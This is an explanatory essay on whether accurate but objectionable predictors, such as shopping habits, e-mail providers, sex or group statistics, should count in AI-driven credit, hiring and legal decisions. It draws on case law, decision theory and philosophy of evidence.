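# When accurate predictions rest on grounds that should not count: inadmissible evidence in AI decisions about people

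## Relevant evidence that may not be used

Lenders, employers, insurers, parole boards and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to predict whether people will repay a loan, stay in a job, fall ill or commit another crime. The systems base these predictions on features, which are pieces of information about a person, such as income or past missed payments. Some features predict the outcome well but seem to the people being judged to be illegitimate grounds for a decision. A feature is an inadmissible ground if it predicts the outcome but ought not to count, or by law may not count, in the decision. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about which features are inadmissible, and why. Many of the clearest examples come from consumer credit, because lenders keep records of who paid.

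### Shops, words and telephones

In the autumn of 2008 American Express cut the credit limit of Kevin Johnson, who ran a public relations firm in Atlanta, from $10,800 to $3,800. One reason it gave in its letter, according to ABC News' *'GMA' Gets Answers* (2009), was that other customers who used their cards where he had recently shopped "have a poor repayment history with American Express". Johnson said that he had never paid late, and his credit score was 764 out of 850, which most experts count as excellent. The company would not tell him which shops it meant. He suspected a Wal-Mart near his home, where he had first used the card the month before. Two days after the broadcast, Cuomo and Shaylor (2009), in *'GMA' Gets Answers*, reported that American Express had dropped shopping patterns from its model. The company conceded that they had been a "contributing factor", and told its representatives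 to say that where a person shopped had never been the only reason for a cut.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, had by then sued CompuCredit, a company that marketed credit cards to people with weak credit ratings. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2008), the agency alleged that a "behavioral" scoring model lowered the limits of customers who used their cards at places including marriage counselors, tire-retreading shops, bars, pool halls and pawnshops. The FTC charged CompuCredit with deception for inviting cardholders to use their credit "whenever and wherever you want" without properly disclosing that some uses would reduce it. On this count, the FTC did not argue that visits to a marriage counselor have no predictive value or that lenders may never consider them. CompuCredit settled in December 2008, without admitting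 a violation, for customer credits that the FTC (2008) put at more than $114 million. Those credits mostly reversed fees challenged separately in the same case, so the total does not measure the harm caused by the scoring.

The news reports on these two companies give no figures for how well a person's choice of shop predicts default. Two academic studies do measure how well similar everyday features predict it.

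Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein (2019), in *When Words Sweat*, collected 122,479 loan requests posted between April 2007 and October 2008 on Prosper, a US website where individuals lend to one another and applicants could write whatever they liked in a text box. Lenders funded 19,446 of the requests, and 35% of those loans ended in default. The researchers trained models on the text alone, on financial and demographic data alone, and on both together, then tested each on loans not used in training. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random payer. Random guessing would score 50%. The text alone scored 66.69% and the financial and demographic data 70.72%, and adding the text to those data improved the score by 2.64%. The word "reinvest" was 4.8 times as likely to appear in a repaid request as in a defaulted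 one, while "god" was twice as likely to appear in a defaulted request.

These loans come from one website around the start of a financial crisis, and a ratio for a single word doesn't account for anything else about the borrower. The signal may also not last, since it depends on borrowers choosing their own words. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (2026) uses ChatGPT to rewrite old Prosper requests and examines how that affects lending. Netzer and colleagues built their model after the loans were made, so it was not used to refuse anyone. Netzer said in American Banker's *Can words used in loan applications reveal creditworthiness?* that the data was informative and that the open questions were whether using it was ethical and legal.

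A German online furniture shop has already used customers' devices and e-mail addresses to decide whom to give credit. It delivered first and collected payment afterwards, so every purchase was a small loan. The shop combined this data with a credit bureau's score to screen out customers whose predicted default rate exceeded 10%. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018) studied 270,399 of its purchases in *On the Rise of FinTechs*. Among customers with a bureau score, 0.94% defaulted, meaning that they ignored three reminders. The default rate was 1.79% for orders from Android devices and 1.07% for orders from Apple's iOS devices. It was 1.96% for customers with a Yahoo address, 0.51% for customers of T-Online, a more expensive German provider, and 5.09% for the few who mistyped their own e-mail address.

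A model that used only ten such features had an AUC of 69.6%, against 68.3% for the bureau score, and the two combined reached 73.6%. The small lead over the bureau deserves little weight, because the ten features' AUC was also 68.3% on customers held back from the fitting. In the version published in 2020, Berg and colleagues write only that the features "match" the bureau's information. That is remarkable for data that any website can collect at almost no cost. Part of the researchers' explanation is that iPhone owners and T-Online customers tend to be better off.

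Customers of other firms had objected to this kind of scoring. Berg, Burg and colleagues recall in *Digital footprints and credit scoring* (2018) that the British newspaper The Sun ran a headline accusing the insurer Admiral of charging drivers more if they had Hotmail addresses.

### How a feature becomes evidence

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants, 10% of whom will default. Of those who will default, 30% recently bought something at a certain discount chain, compared with 10% of those who will repay.

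| | Feature present | Feature absent | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will default | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Will repay | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |
| Share who default | 25% | 8% | 10% |

Before the lender knows anything about an applicant, the risk of default is 10%. Once it learns that the feature is present, the applicant belongs to a group of 120 people of whom 30 will default, so the risk is 25%. Odds give the same result. The feature is three times as common among defaulters as among payers, so its presence triples the odds of default, from 1:9 to 3:9. The calculation is the same whatever the reason defaulters shop there more often, but the result depends on how common default is overall. If only 1 applicant in 100 defaulted, roughly the rate at the furniture shop, the same feature would raise the risk from 1% to about 3%.

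The 25% figure is a prediction, and the lender then decides whether to refuse the loan, charge more interest, lend less or ignore the figure. The person it decides about is the decision subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of bail, where a tool estimates how likely an arrested person is to reoffend and a court then sets bail high, low or not at all. An estimate of 70% is accurate if seven in ten people who receive it reoffend. Because the prediction and the decision are separate, a person can accept the first and still contest the second. A lender can also know that a feature predicts default and choose not to act on it.

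### Three complaints that sound alike

An applicant whom this lender refuses because of the discount chain might object that the feature is inaccurate. Perhaps the figures of 30% and 10% come from old data, or only from people the lender accepted. Netzer and colleagues acknowledge that their own work has the second limit, because nobody knows whether the rejected borrowers would have repaid. Repayment records can in principle settle this factual dispute.

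The applicant might instead mean that the feature is too weak to decide the matter alone. Of the 120 people who have it, 90 would repay, so a lender that refused all of them would avoid 30 defaults but turn away 90 good customers. Johnson made this complaint when he contrasted his spotless record with one shopping trip. The remedy is to look at more features. When American Express insisted that shopping patterns were never the sole reason for a cut, it answered only this complaint. Some philosophers go further and argue that naked statistical evidence, meaning only how common something is in a person's group, cannot justify a judgment about that person, however common it is.

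Or the applicant might mean that the feature is accurate but should not count. More and better data cannot meet this complaint. In an example from the philosopher Hinsch's *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026), an employer expects women to leave leadership posts earlier than men because more of them do. An ambitious applicant who has never thought of leaving objects to being judged by her group. The employer could add her age, education and professional record to the calculation, and all of these might help her. But as long as the difference between the groups persisted, her sex would still lower the estimate, and Hinsch grants that one may still have qualms about that. The debate over inadmissible grounds concerns this complaint, which is easy to overlook because people who feel it often argue that the feature is inaccurate or weak. Johnson defended his record, but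 he also told ABC News that he thought nobody would agree to discrimination "based on where they shop", an objection that would stand even if the company's statistics were perfect.

The complaint is strongest where legislators have written it into law. The law bars the use of protected characteristics, such as race, sex, religion and age, in certain decisions, but it allows exceptions. Hinsch notes, for example, that insurers may charge young drivers more because the higher premiums reflect a real difference in claims.

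Removing a protected characteristic from the data does not remove all the information about it. A proxy is a permitted feature that carries information about an excluded one and can stand in for it. The word "god" in a loan request may be a proxy for religion, and a neighborhood store may be a proxy for race. Owning an iPhone is evidence of income, but a lender may ask about income, so the phone is a proxy in this sense only if it also carries information about something the lender must exclude. Berg and colleagues raise that possibility for the features in their own study.

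But many disputed grounds have no close tie to any protected characteristic. Zuiderveen Borgesius, in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018), warned that most discrimination statutes do not cover a system that sorts people into new classes unrelated to protected characteristics, even if the sorting is unfair. People who retread their tires may be such a class. If their objection to CompuCredit's scoring is a good one, it has to rest on something other than a protected characteristic.

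### What courts refuse to hear

Courts routinely exclude true and relevant information, though a lender might say that doing so makes no sense. In US federal trials, *Rule 404. Character Evidence; Crimes or Other Acts* (2015) of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars the use of a person's character to prove that the person acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. A prosecutor may not argue that the accused probably committed this burglary because he is dishonest or has committed burglaries before. But the court may admit evidence of an earlier crime for another purpose, such as showing a motive or a plan, and an accused person may offer evidence of his own good character, which the prosecutor may then rebut.

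The U.S. Supreme Court gave the classic statement of the reason in *Michelson v. United States* (1948), before the rule was written down. Solomon Michelson, on trial for bribing a federal revenue agent, said that the agent had demanded the money, and he called witnesses to his good reputation. The prosecutor asked four of them whether they had heard of his arrest, 27 years earlier, for receiving stolen goods. The Court allowed the question because Michelson had raised the subject of his character himself. Justice Jackson, writing for the Court, explained why the prosecution may not raise it first. He wrote that character is relevant and that a criminal past might logically persuade a jury, but that jurors give it so much weight that they prejudge a person with a bad record and deny him a fair chance to answer the particular charge. Courts therefore exclude such evidence "despite its admitted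 probative value", to prevent confusion, unfair surprise and undue prejudice.

How far this reasoning applies to AI systems depends on which reason for the rule matters most. If the only worry were that jurors overrate a bad record, a well-built model would avoid the problem, because the invented lender's model can give the feature exactly the weight that the figures of 30% and 10% support. But even a model that weighed the record correctly would not address the concern that people should answer for what they did on the occasion in question. The official notes to Rule 404 quote a California law commission that feared jurors would punish "the bad man" whatever the evidence about the event showed. The same passage also calls character evidence "of slight probative value", so the rule rests partly on the weakness of the evidence as well.

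The purpose of the decision matters as well. A criminal court asks whether someone did a particular thing, while a lender asks what someone will probably do. Past defaults are the nearest thing in credit to a criminal record, yet they are the most ordinary feature in a credit score. Hinsch concludes that nobody can tell whether a characteristic justifies unequal treatment without knowing the purpose and setting of the decision. The character rule shows that an institution can have respectable reasons for knowingly giving up some accuracy for the sake of something else, but because courts and lenders have different purposes, it does not determine which features a lender should ignore.

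Writers disagree about what those reasons might be for AI systems. Some hold that any accurate predictor may count. Others deny that group statistics are evidence about a person, argue that past injustice can taint a prediction, or say that decisions must rest on grounds that the people being judged could accept. Some laws forbid particular grounds, while others judge a system by its effects, as the US doctrine of disparate impact does. That doctrine targets neutral-looking rules that fall more heavily on a protected group without sufficient justification.

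## The case for using every accurate predictor

A lender cannot know in advance whether an applicant will repay, so it can only compare the applicant with past borrowers. People who favor using every accurate predictor argue that all judgments about strangers rely on what other people did, so ignoring one true pattern doesn't make a decision fairer. In their view, it makes the decision less accurate, and the extra mistakes harm someone.

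### Judging the individual also means generalizing

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended generalization in his book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*. In Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004), he calls it the "stock in trade" of insurers and points out that everyone else generalizes too. People choose an airline by its safety record, and most would rather take investment advice from a retired federal judge than from a former used-car salesman. In joint work on the law's distrust of such inferences, Schauer and Zeckhauser give the example of a doctor who diagnoses hepatitis from yellow skin and nausea, although some rare diseases produce the same symptoms.

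Critics usually reply that a decision-maker should look at the individual instead. Schauer answers in a draft chapter, *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), that looking at the individual is also a way of generalizing. He imagines a blind passenger who testifies from the sound that a bus forced the car off the road. The passenger is relying on the fact that most such sounds have come from buses in the past. Sighted witnesses do the same with shapes and colors without noticing. Schauer adds that eyewitnesses often misremember, or see what they expect to see, so nobody can assume that individual assessment leads to fewer mistakes.

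This argument shows that generalizing is unavoidable, but not that every accurate generalization is acceptable. Schauer himself told Harvard Magazine that people tend to overuse race and ethnicity because they are so easy to see. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, he said, flight attendants had more reason to fear a paroled explosives expert who had paid cash for a one-way ticket than a young man from the Middle East, but they could not have picked out the expert by sight. He also thought that when airports ignore ethnicity, the usual consequence is that passengers have to arrive perhaps 30 minutes earlier, not that more people die. An AI system that weighs hundreds of features at once may avoid the overuse, but people would still have to decide whether the extra accuracy justifies using race and ethnicity.

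### Formulas against experts

Evidence that statistical rules predict well goes back almost a century. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes a 1928 study in which the sociologist Ernest Burgess compared a simple tally with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois parole board. Burgess scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as whether he had held a job, and added up the points. Predictions that a man would keep the terms of his parole were right 85% and 80% of the time for the two psychiatrists and 86% of the time for the tally. Predictions of a violation were right 30% and 51% of the time for the psychiatrists and 51% of the time for the tally. The tally also gave a prediction for every man, including those the psychiatrists marked as uncertain.

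In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl concluded that a formula would never predict worse than an expert given the same data, as long as the question had only a few possible answers. Later reviews largely support him. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues compared experts with formulas on 136 predictions. The formula was at least five percentage points more accurate in 46% of them and about as accurate in 48%. Experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%.

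Recht thinks this result follows almost by definition from how Meehl set up the contest. If the judges score predictions by their average success, the best prediction for any set of people with identical data is the rate at which the outcome occurs among them. For example, of the invented lender's 120 applicants who had shopped at the discount chain, 30 default. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result, with a default counted as 1 and a repayment as 0, so lower is better. Predicting 25% for all 120 scores 0.1875, the best score any single number can achieve. Predicting 10%, which ignores where they shopped, scores 0.21. An expert may still notice something outside the data. In Meehl's example, a professor goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Meehl answered that someone should then count how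 often the expert's exceptions turn out to be right, which is again a statistical test.

The studies compare two ways of combining the same information, so they are good evidence for letting a formula do the combining but much weaker evidence about which features it should contain. Burgess's tally would still have been a formula with only 20 factors. Recht, who does not want the final decision left to the actuary, also warns that too many features can make consistent patterns harder to find and that rules lose accuracy as the population changes.

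### Who pays for an ignored predictor

Insurance offers an argument based on fairness as well as accuracy. Under the principle of actuarial fairness, each customer should pay a premium that matches the insurer's best estimate of what their claims will cost. On this view, the other customers subsidize anyone who pays less.

The same reasoning applies to credit. Suppose the invented lender accepts all 1,000 applicants, loses $60 on each default, and charges everyone an upfront fee to cover the expected losses. If it uses the discount-chain feature, the 120 people who have it pay $15 each and the other 880 pay about $4.77. If it ignores the feature, everyone pays $6. The 120 then save $9 each, and the other 880 together pay the extra $1,080. Car insurance is a real example. Hinsch notes that women cause fewer accidents than men on average, yet pay the same where the insurer must ignore sex.

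The principle treats people less as individuals than it seems to. Of the 120 people who would pay the higher fee, 90 would repay. Schauer says that when he buys a sports car, he pays for the risk-taking of most sports-car owners, although he could prove to his insurer that he does not take such risks. He uses the example to show how readily people accept this practice, but it also shows that an insurer may not look for more information about a customer even when it could get it.

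Hinsch defends the use of statistical predictors, including sex, but requires a model to be equally reliable for each group as well as accurate overall. If 25% of the men whom a model marked as bad risks defaulted, but only 15% of the women did, a woman marked as a bad risk would be more likely than a man with the same mark to be wrongly denied a loan. Predictions can easily be less reliable for groups with a short record. Because fewer women have held leadership posts, for example, employers have less data on successful women and make less reliable predictions about female applicants. Hinsch also holds that an accurate model can still be unjust because of how heavily it burdens each person or how it affects inequality in society.

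Economists call much of this behavior statistical discrimination, in which an employer uses group membership to estimate something it cannot observe. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, contrast it with Gary Becker's older theory, which attributes discrimination to employers' tastes. In Edmund Phelps's 1972 version, tests measure the ability of minority workers less precisely. A rational employer with no ill will therefore gives their scores less weight and relies more on the group average, so a minority applicant gets less credit for an excellent score than someone else would.

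### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that supports the general rule. He showed that looking at a piece of evidence for free before choosing never lowers a decision-maker's expected utility, which is the average value of a choice's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

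Suppose that a repaid loan earns the lender $10, a default costs it $60 and a refusal brings in nothing.

| | Share of applicants | Average result of lending | Average result of refusing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 12% | −$7.50 | $0 | Refuse |
| Feature absent | 88% | +$4.43 | $0 | Lend |

A lender that ignores the feature has to treat everyone alike. Its best policy is to lend to everyone, which earns $3.00 per applicant, because the 900 good loans bring in $9,000 and the 100 bad ones lose $6,000. A lender that uses the feature refuses the 120 and lends to the other 880. It earns $8,100 on the good loans and loses $4,200 on the bad ones, which nets $3.90 per applicant.

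The general proof has the same structure. Let P(e) be the probability that the evidence turns out to be e, and let V(a|e) be the expected value of an act a once e is known. An act chosen in advance is worth the sum of P(e) × V(a|e) over all the possible results e. A decision-maker who looks first can take the best act for each result:

Σ P(e) × max V(a|e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × V(a|e)

The left side is at least as large because the best act given each result is at least as good for that result as any act fixed beforehand. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that chooses the best tax regime separately for each state. The total cannot be lower than under the best single regime for the whole country. The two sides are equal when the evidence would never change the choice. If a default cost only $20, loans to the 120 would still earn $2.50 each on average, so the lender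 would accept everyone whether or not it looked at the evidence.

Ahmed and Salow list the conditions under which looking at more evidence can be expected to help. Looking must not use up money, time or anything else the decision-maker cares about, and it must not affect the events on which success depends. The gain is only expected, since good evidence can mislead in a particular case. Ahmed and Salow also describe an exception, a glance at an unmarked clock after which the observer cannot tell exactly what the glance revealed, but a recorded yes or no about a purchase raises no such problem. The percentages must also be right, which matters more for lending. A lender that relies on old figures of 25% and 8% may lose money by using the feature.

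### The nine who would have repaid

The $3.90 goes to the lender. Of every 12 people it refuses, 9 would have repaid, and the calculation counts only the $10 the lender fails to earn from each of them, not what they lose by being refused. The theorem does not imply that those 9 people, or everyone taken together, are better off.

Defenders reply that the other three matter too. Lending to all 12 would bring in $90 from the nine and lose $180 on the three, and the lender would have to recover the difference from its other customers or its owners. This is a fair point about who bears the burden, but it does not show that the nine should bear it.

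A better reply is to look for more evidence. Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, applies Good's proof to hiring. A woodworking factory needs someone strong, and men are stronger on average. If the factory hires by sex, a very strong woman loses out. If it tests each applicant's strength, sex no longer helps predict who can do the job, provided the tests cover everything that directly affects performance. Statisticians say the test result "screens off" sex. On this view, accuracy and fairness conflict because there is too little information, and suppressing a feature makes the shortage worse.

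Schurz admits that the solution fails when an employer cannot measure the directly relevant qualities. Using sex as a predictor then raises the expected quality of the person hired but also leads to some unfair choices. He counts a choice as unfair when the less competent of two candidates wins. He argues that choosing at random, which many people regard as fair, would usually produce more unfair choices and worse hires.

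The loan case shows why a lender may not collect the missing information. Knowing exactly who among the 120 would repay would let the lender make 90 more good loans, each earning $10, so the information is worth only $7.50 per person. If a closer look at each person costs more than that, the lender will not take it, however much the loan would mean to the nine.

### Predictions that make themselves true

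Good's proof assumes that using the evidence does not change the facts. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1973 that this assumption can fail in hiring, because workers decide how much to invest in their skills partly based on how they expect employers to treat them. Coate and Loury modeled this process for promotions.

The model has two groups of workers with the same abilities. Each worker decides whether to become qualified. Employers then see the worker's group and the result of an imperfect test, and decide whom to promote. The following numbers are invented to fit the paper's simplest example. Promotion is worth 1 to a worker, and workers' costs of qualifying are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A qualified worker passes the test 40% of the time and otherwise gets an unclear result. An unqualified worker fails 80% of the time and otherwise gets an unclear result. An employer gains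 1 by promoting a qualified worker and loses 3 by promoting an unqualified one, so it should promote people with unclear results only if at least 75% of them are qualified.

| | Employers expect most of the group to be qualified | Employers expect few to be qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with unclear results | Promoted | Passed over |
| Chance of promotion if qualified | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of promotion if unqualified | 20% | 0% |
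| Share of the group that qualifies | 80% | 40% |
| Qualified workers among the unclear results | 92% | 67% |
| Employer's profit per worker | 0.68 | 0.16 |

In the left-hand column, qualifying raises a worker's chance of promotion by 80 percentage points, so everyone whose cost is below 0.8 qualifies. Almost all the unclear results then come from qualified workers, and employers are right to trust them. In the right-hand column, qualifying raises the chance by only 40 points, so fewer workers qualify and employers are right to be suspicious of unclear results. In both cases, employers' beliefs lead workers to make choices that confirm those beliefs. If employers start with a high opinion of one group and a low opinion of the other, group membership becomes an accurate predictor of skill even though the groups began as equals.

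If one employer alone gave the distrusted group the benefit of the doubt, its profit on those workers would fall from 0.16 to 0.04. Workers do not know which employer they will meet, so one employer's policy would not lead more of them to qualify. Good's theorem therefore holds for each employer separately, and each should use group membership in its decisions. If all employers stopped using it together, they could earn 0.68, and the workers would gain too.

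The model gives critics of accurate prediction a strong example, but it doesn't support every remedy. Coate and Loury find that requiring employers to treat equal test results equally would work if a regulator could see everything the employers saw, but they think that is unlikely. A quota requiring equal promotion rates can remove the stereotype or deepen it, depending on the conditions. With the numbers above, if the distrusted group makes up less than about 19% of the workforce, the most profitable way for employers to comply is to promote three-quarters of the group's members who fail the test. An unqualified member then has an 80% chance of promotion, and the share of the group who qualify falls from 40% to 20%.

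Defenders can also point out that the model shows the trap is possible but does not measure how often it occurs. Competition might reward firms with better beliefs, but Coate and Loury leave this out by giving all employers the same beliefs. Coate and Loury also note that a single firm whose workers build up their skills on the job could test its beliefs by trying different promotion standards. The trap also depends on fixed wages. If workers could post a bond that they would forfeit on proving unqualified, the distrust might disappear. The mechanism also works only if people respond to the rule and most decision-makers apply it. One furniture shop that marks down Yahoo addresses is unlikely to change how its customers manage their money, but a score that most lenders buy might.

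### The outcome that counts

A formula's value depends on the outcome it predicts. The German furniture shop counted any customer who ignored three reminders as a defaulter, whatever the reason. A parole record shows whether a man broke the law again but not whether his release helped his children. In his account of Meehl, Recht argues that once people agree on the outcome and the score, they have already fixed which rule is best. He writes that doctors and judges often consider benefits that the score leaves out.

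Schurz would add the missing values to the utilities, since the theorem holds for any utilities. An employer who wants more women in a profession can count that as part of the value of a hire, which makes sex directly relevant. The lender could count each refusal of a good payer as a loss to the applicant. If it set that loss at $12, refusing the 120 applicants would cost an average of $9 each and lending to them only $7.50, so it would lend to everyone. Using the feature would still not harm the lender's calculation, but the feature would no longer be a reason to refuse anyone.

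This reply is mathematically sound, and it greatly reduces what the theorem can show. Anyone who cites the theorem in favor of refusing the 120 has already decided how much the nine matter. The theorem also has a premise that adjusting the utilities cannot repair. Schurz's version of the proof assumes that the value of a result depends on the act and how the world turns out, not on the evidence behind the act. In the loan case, this means that refusing a good payer is equally bad whether the lender relied on her missed payments or on the shop where she bought her shoes. Kevin Johnson's objection to the use of shopping patterns conflicts with this assumption. If the ground itself can make a refusal worse, then using the evidence can do harm, and Good's theorem covers only evidence that is harmless to use. Defenders of accuracy can fairly ask what that harm is when the prediction is correct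 and the applicant would have lost the loan either way.

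## The objection that group statistics are not evidence about a person

One answer is that the lender never had evidence about the applicant herself. It knows that a quarter of the people who shop at the discount chain default, but not whether she will, and on this view, facts about the other 119 shoppers cannot justify refusing her. Lawyers and philosophers have debated this idea since the 1970s, mostly through imaginary trials, and have recently applied it to algorithms.

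### Puzzles from the courtroom

In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo that many spectators had entered without paying. Suppose 1,000 people are in the stands, only 20 paid and nobody issued tickets. The organizer sues one spectator, Alfred, for the price of admission. The chance that Alfred owes the money is 98%, and a civil claim only has to be more likely true than not. Yet if this evidence were enough, the organizer could sue all 1,000 spectators, win every case and collect from 20 people who had already paid.

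The legal scholar Charles Nesson made the puzzle harder in 1979 by moving it to a murder trial. In the version writers now usually tell, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard, and nobody can tell from the evidence which prisoner took no part. Nesson's own version carried a 4% risk of error, according to Shaviro in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*. A prosecutor charges Hank, who was in the yard and so has a 99% chance of being guilty. Suppose instead that a witness says she saw Hank strike the guard, and that such witnesses are right 95% of the time. Most people would convict Hank on the witness's word but not on the count of prisoners, although the witness is five times as likely to be wrong.

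In the third standard case, a bus injures a woman at night. She can't say whose bus it was, but one company runs 90% of the buses in the area. The case is modeled on *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), in which the highest court of Massachusetts refused to hold a bus company liable on evidence of this kind. German courts likewise do not treat a high probability as proof by itself (Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl, *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, 2023).

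In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells tested whether ordinary people share these reactions. *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (Tripp, 2010) reproduces the story he used. Mrs. Prob, who is colorblind, sues the Blue Bus Company because a bus ran over her dog. Only the Blue Bus Company and the Grey Bus Company use the road. Wells told some mock jurors that Blue Bus accounted for 80% of the traffic on the road. He told others that an attendant at a weigh station, ten minutes' drive away, had logged a blue bus ten minutes before the accident, and that his log was right 80% of the time. Both groups put the chance that Blue Bus was responsible at about 80%. But only 8.2% of the jurors who heard the traffic figures found the company liable, compared with 67.1% of those who heard about the log.

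Wells then tried evidence from tire tracks. An official testified that the prints matched 80% of Blue Bus's vehicles and 20% of Grey Bus's, and jurors tended not to hold Blue Bus liable. In another version, the official said that his matching technique was right 80% of the time and that he believed a blue bus had killed the dog. Those jurors tended to hold the company liable, though they still put the probability that a blue bus had killed the dog at 80%. Every juror heard about a 20% chance of error, so these results cannot be explained by Shaviro's suggestion that statistics may trouble people simply because they make the risk of error so visible.

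It is harder to say why jurors hesitate to rely on statistics alone. Wells thought that jurors ignore evidence that would be the same whichever company was responsible, but later experiments contradicted him. *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999) also tested whether people prefer human testimony. According to Tripp, jurors accepted a computer program's conclusion about the bus as readily as a person's. The best-supported explanation was that jurors hesitate when they can easily imagine the other company's bus hitting the dog, but it accounted for only part of the effect.

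Zamir, Ritov and Teichman (2014) report four experiments in *Seeing is Believing*. They found that people are reluctant to impose liability based on indirect evidence, even after controlling for whether the evidence is statistical, and they call this an "anti-inference bias". Most philosophical theories of what statistical evidence lacks start from reactions to cases like these. If people resist any evidence that requires an inference, some of those theories may be defenses of a quirk of human judgment.

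### What the count of prisoners lacks

The simplest theory is that the witness's testimony is about Hank, while the count supports only a generalization. Schauer's blind passenger example has already cast doubt on this theory, because a court believes a witness only by assuming that people generally see and remember well enough. Philosophers have looked for a subtler difference between the two kinds of evidence.

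Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that evidence against a person must have an appropriate causal connection to what the person did. If Hank hit the guard, that caused the witness to see it and say so. A bus company's share of the traffic has no such connection to the accident. Chiao (2023) observes in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law* that the prison yard fits this theory less well. If Hank took part, his attack is one of the 99 counted, and if he had stood aside the count would have been 98. Thomson's defenders can answer that this is not the right kind of causal link, but then they need to say what the right kind is.

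David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed in 2012 that the missing quality is sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if its holder would most probably not have held it had it been false. If Hank had been innocent, the witness would probably not have named him, and the court would not have believed him guilty. But a court that convicts when 99 of 100 prisoners are guilty would presumably also convict when 98 are, so it would have believed Hank guilty even if he had been innocent. The same idea explains a puzzle about lotteries. Someone with a ticket in an enormous lottery does not seem to know that it lost before seeing the result, but does seem to know after reading the winning number in a newspaper, even if a misprint is exactly as likely as a win.

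An honest but mistaken witness is a problem for this theory. Suppose she names Hank, who is innocent. Her testimony exists although the accusation is false, so it is not sensitive, and under the theory it belongs in the same class as the count. Schmidt and colleagues object that a judge would have to know who did it before knowing which kind of evidence was presented. Enoch and colleagues reply that the evidence only needs to be sensitive when the accusation is true. This preserves the classification but still gives the judge little help in an actual trial.

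Martin Smith designed his theory to avoid that difficulty. On his account, evidence gives a claim normic support if it would take more explaining for the evidence to be true and the claim false than for both to be true. If a video shows Hank hitting the guard and he turns out to be innocent, something must have gone wrong, perhaps because someone tampered with the tape. If the only evidence is that all but one of the prisoners joined in, and Hank turns out to be the one who stood aside, there is nothing to explain, because it had to be somebody. Like a misleading video, a witness's mistake needs explaining, so her testimony counts as individual evidence whether she is right or wrong.

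DNA evidence is the hard case for Smith's theory. When police find a suspect by searching a database, the main evidence is that very few people share the genetic profile from the crime scene. An innocent man who shared it would be extraordinarily unlucky, but the match seems to need no more explanation than Hank's being the innocent prisoner. Smith's theory thus appears to rule out convictions that courts hand down and most people accept.

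Other philosophers, including Sarah Moss and Clayton Littlejohn, connect legal proof with knowing that the defendant did it. Moss holds that anyone forming a belief about a person has to consider that the person may be an exception to the statistics. On this view, the court does not know that Hank is guilty, because the count of prisoners cannot rule out that he is the exception. Chiao replies that in the bus case it is unclear whether the statistic is about a person (the driver) or a thing (the bus).

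Enoch and his co-authors imagine parents choosing the legal system in which their children will live. In one system, courts convict only people they know, or think they know, to be guilty. In the other, courts use less respectable evidence but convict fewer innocent people. Enoch and his co-authors expect parents to choose the courts that make fewer mistakes, and they call the opposite choice "knowledge fetishism". This is a good argument against requiring knowledge for its own sake.

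They still object to convicting on the count, because it weakens the reason to obey the law. A prisoner who expects to be convicted simply for being in the yard gains nothing by standing aside. Chiao accepts the logic but doubts the effect is generally large, since few people know how courts use evidence and other reasons would keep most from killing a guard. The argument also applies only partly to lending. A borrower can usually still improve her own record by repaying, but shopping at certain stores can reduce her access to credit however reliably she pays.

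Lara Buchak starts from blame instead of proof. In her example, someone steals a phone from a room in which only Jake and Barbara were present, and men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. The chance that Jake took it is 10 in 11, or about 91%. Buchak argues that the owner can be 91% confident that Jake took the phone but cannot blame him, because blame requires a belief that he did it, and a fact about men doesn't justify that belief. Blaming him 91% as much doesn't help, because how much blame a thief deserves depends on how bad the theft was, not on how sure anyone is of the thief's identity.

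This describes criminal verdicts well, and Hank could make the same protest as Jake. But it does not explain why people also hesitate in the bus case, where the court only has to decide who pays. Chiao notes that courts hold defendants liable on statistics in some mass-injury cases, where the harm is clear and only the wrongdoer's identity is in doubt.

Bolinger argues in *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence* that statistical evidence has no special defect. A court that reaches a verdict stops looking for evidence and stops allowing for the chance that it is wrong. Bolinger thinks this is rational only if the probability that the verdict is right is high enough, given how bad a mistake would be, and is unlikely to change much as more evidence comes in.

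Statistics about a group often fail the test of stability. Hank's 99% would fall sharply if we learned that he is a pacifist and that only 5% of pacifists ever join an assault. Bolinger also cites admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but the pattern reversed within departments. The overall gap arose because women had applied in larger numbers to the departments that rejected most applicants.

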